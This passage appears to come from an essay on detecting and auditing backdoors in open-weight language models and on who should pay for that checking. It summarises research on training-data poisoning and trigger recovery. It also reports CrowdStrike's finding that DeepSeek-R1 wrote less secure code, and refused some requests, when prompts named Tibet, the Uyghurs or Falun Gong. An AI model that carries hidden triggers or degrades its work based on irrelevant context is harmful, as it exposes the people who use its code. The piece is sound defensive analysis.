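An attacker who contributes only training data has less power. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers attackers who can influence a model only through the labels on its training examples, as in many studies of poisoned language models. If those examples can teach the model when to misbehave, a defender with as many labelled examples can train a model to recognise the same triggers. Such an attacker therefore can't keep the trigger rule secret the way a cryptographic key is secret.

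Kaneko's result is encouraging but doesn't provide a scanner. It concerns working out a backdoor's trigger rule, not detecting that a backdoor exists. The defender must also start with examples of inputs that set off the backdoor, and finding them is usually the hard part.

As an alternative to detection, Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the company training the model prove that it carried out the agreed training correctly, using random numbers it did not choose. Producing the proof would take considerably more computing than the training. The method also works only if the client knows exactly how to train the model and is paying only for the computing. People who download a finished model from a hub don't meet that condition, because its maker has already decided how to train it.

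### Strange behaviour without a known cause

A test that reveals a flaw may not show whether anyone intended it. *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), by the security company CrowdStrike, reports on tests of the full open-weight version of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025. CrowdStrike gave the model 50 programming tasks and varied the description of the customer, which should not have affected the code.

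Without any such description, 19% of the answers contained vulnerable code. When the model was told the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, the share rose to 27.2%. References to the Uyghurs and the banned spiritual movement Falun Gong also led to significantly less secure code, and the model refused 45% of the requests that mentioned Falun Gong.

The Tibet figure probably exaggerates the effect. CrowdStrike tried 121 descriptions and highlighted an extreme result. It collected 250 answers for each description, so 27.2% means 68 vulnerable answers, compared with the 47 or 48 that a 19% rate would produce. Some gaps of that size would appear by chance among so many comparisons. The grader was also a language model, which agreed with a human about 91% of the time in a sample of 85 answers. But several politically sensitive subjects had the same effect, so chance is unlikely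 to explain the whole pattern.

From the outside, this looks much like a learned backdoor, because an irrelevant phrase makes the code less secure. But CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code on purpose. It suggests that training the model to follow the Chinese government's political line may have taught it to associate these groups with negative things, and that this affected the code it writes, but says it doesn't have enough information to determine the cause.

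That explanation is plausible, but the test can't rule out a deliberate backdoor. Records of the training data might help, though they might be incomplete. Insecure code is dangerous to users whether or not anyone planned it, but intent matters a great deal when a university is deciding whether to punish a student or a hub is deciding whether to ban an account. A fair rule would let universities and hubs withdraw a model because of its behaviour, but require further evidence before they punish its uploader.

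### Who pays for checking?

A company that offers a model only through its own service can monitor use and fix a problem for everyone at once. Releasing the weights shifts much of that work to other people. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a guide from the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese model developer Z.AI, points out that a fix to an open-weight model helps only if its users install it. The guide also describes an advantage of openness, which is that outside researchers can examine the model for faults and compare its behaviour with the developer's claims.

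That advantage exists only if someone examines the model. Casper and colleagues warn that open-weight models often pass through many hands, which gives more people a chance to introduce a backdoor and makes it harder to decide who is responsible. Each person in the chain may also assume that someone else has already checked.

Leaving users to check models themselves is wasteful. If a hypothetical 1,000 companies each spend $500 checking the same model, they spend $500,000 in total, while a hub could pay for one check and publish the result. Large users would still need to test the model in their own products, but they wouldn't all have to repeat the basic scan. Hugging Face is the obvious organisation to run that scan, and developers could pay for deeper audits of their most important releases.

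A government that rewards releases creates some of the checking work, so it could pay part of the cost, for example by setting aside a tenth of its prize money to check the winning models. This would be fairer than leaving the hub to clean up, as the tea protocol left the package registries to do.

### Giving credit for audits and documentation

Universities could also give credit for checking models. A student might audit a popular model, improve its documentation, or trace which dataset a derivative came from. This work helps other people directly and doesn't add another model to the hub.

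Compressed copies, which many people use, would make a particularly good assignment. If a converter publishes its tool and settings, a student can usually repeat the conversion and compare the result with the published file. A match is strong evidence that the copy is faithful, but a mismatch may have an innocent cause, such as a different version of the tool, so the student would report it for investigation. An examiner can check the student's work by repeating the conversion.

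Paying auditors for each problem they report would encourage junk reports like those that curl received. It would also leave most honest work unpaid, because nearly all models are free of malware. At the rate found in the November scan, an auditor who checked 1,000 GGUF repositories would have about a 2% chance of finding a bad one. Paying for each completed audit would avoid these problems, but it would also reward auditors who approve models without checking them.

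A hub could identify auditors who approve files without checking them by mixing a few harmless test files, made to look suspicious, into their work without saying which they are. A careful auditor would notice most of them. The hub could then pay a flat fee per audit and drop auditors who kept missing the test files. This would work for malicious code and incomplete records, but it would be much less useful for learned backdoors, because even a careful auditor may not have a test that can find them.

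Rewards for documentation are easier to get wrong, because a language model can write a convincing model card in seconds. Credit should depend on a few facts that someone else can verify, such as the exact version of the parent model, the datasets used and the file hashes. An examiner could pick one of these facts at random and ask the student to demonstrate it.
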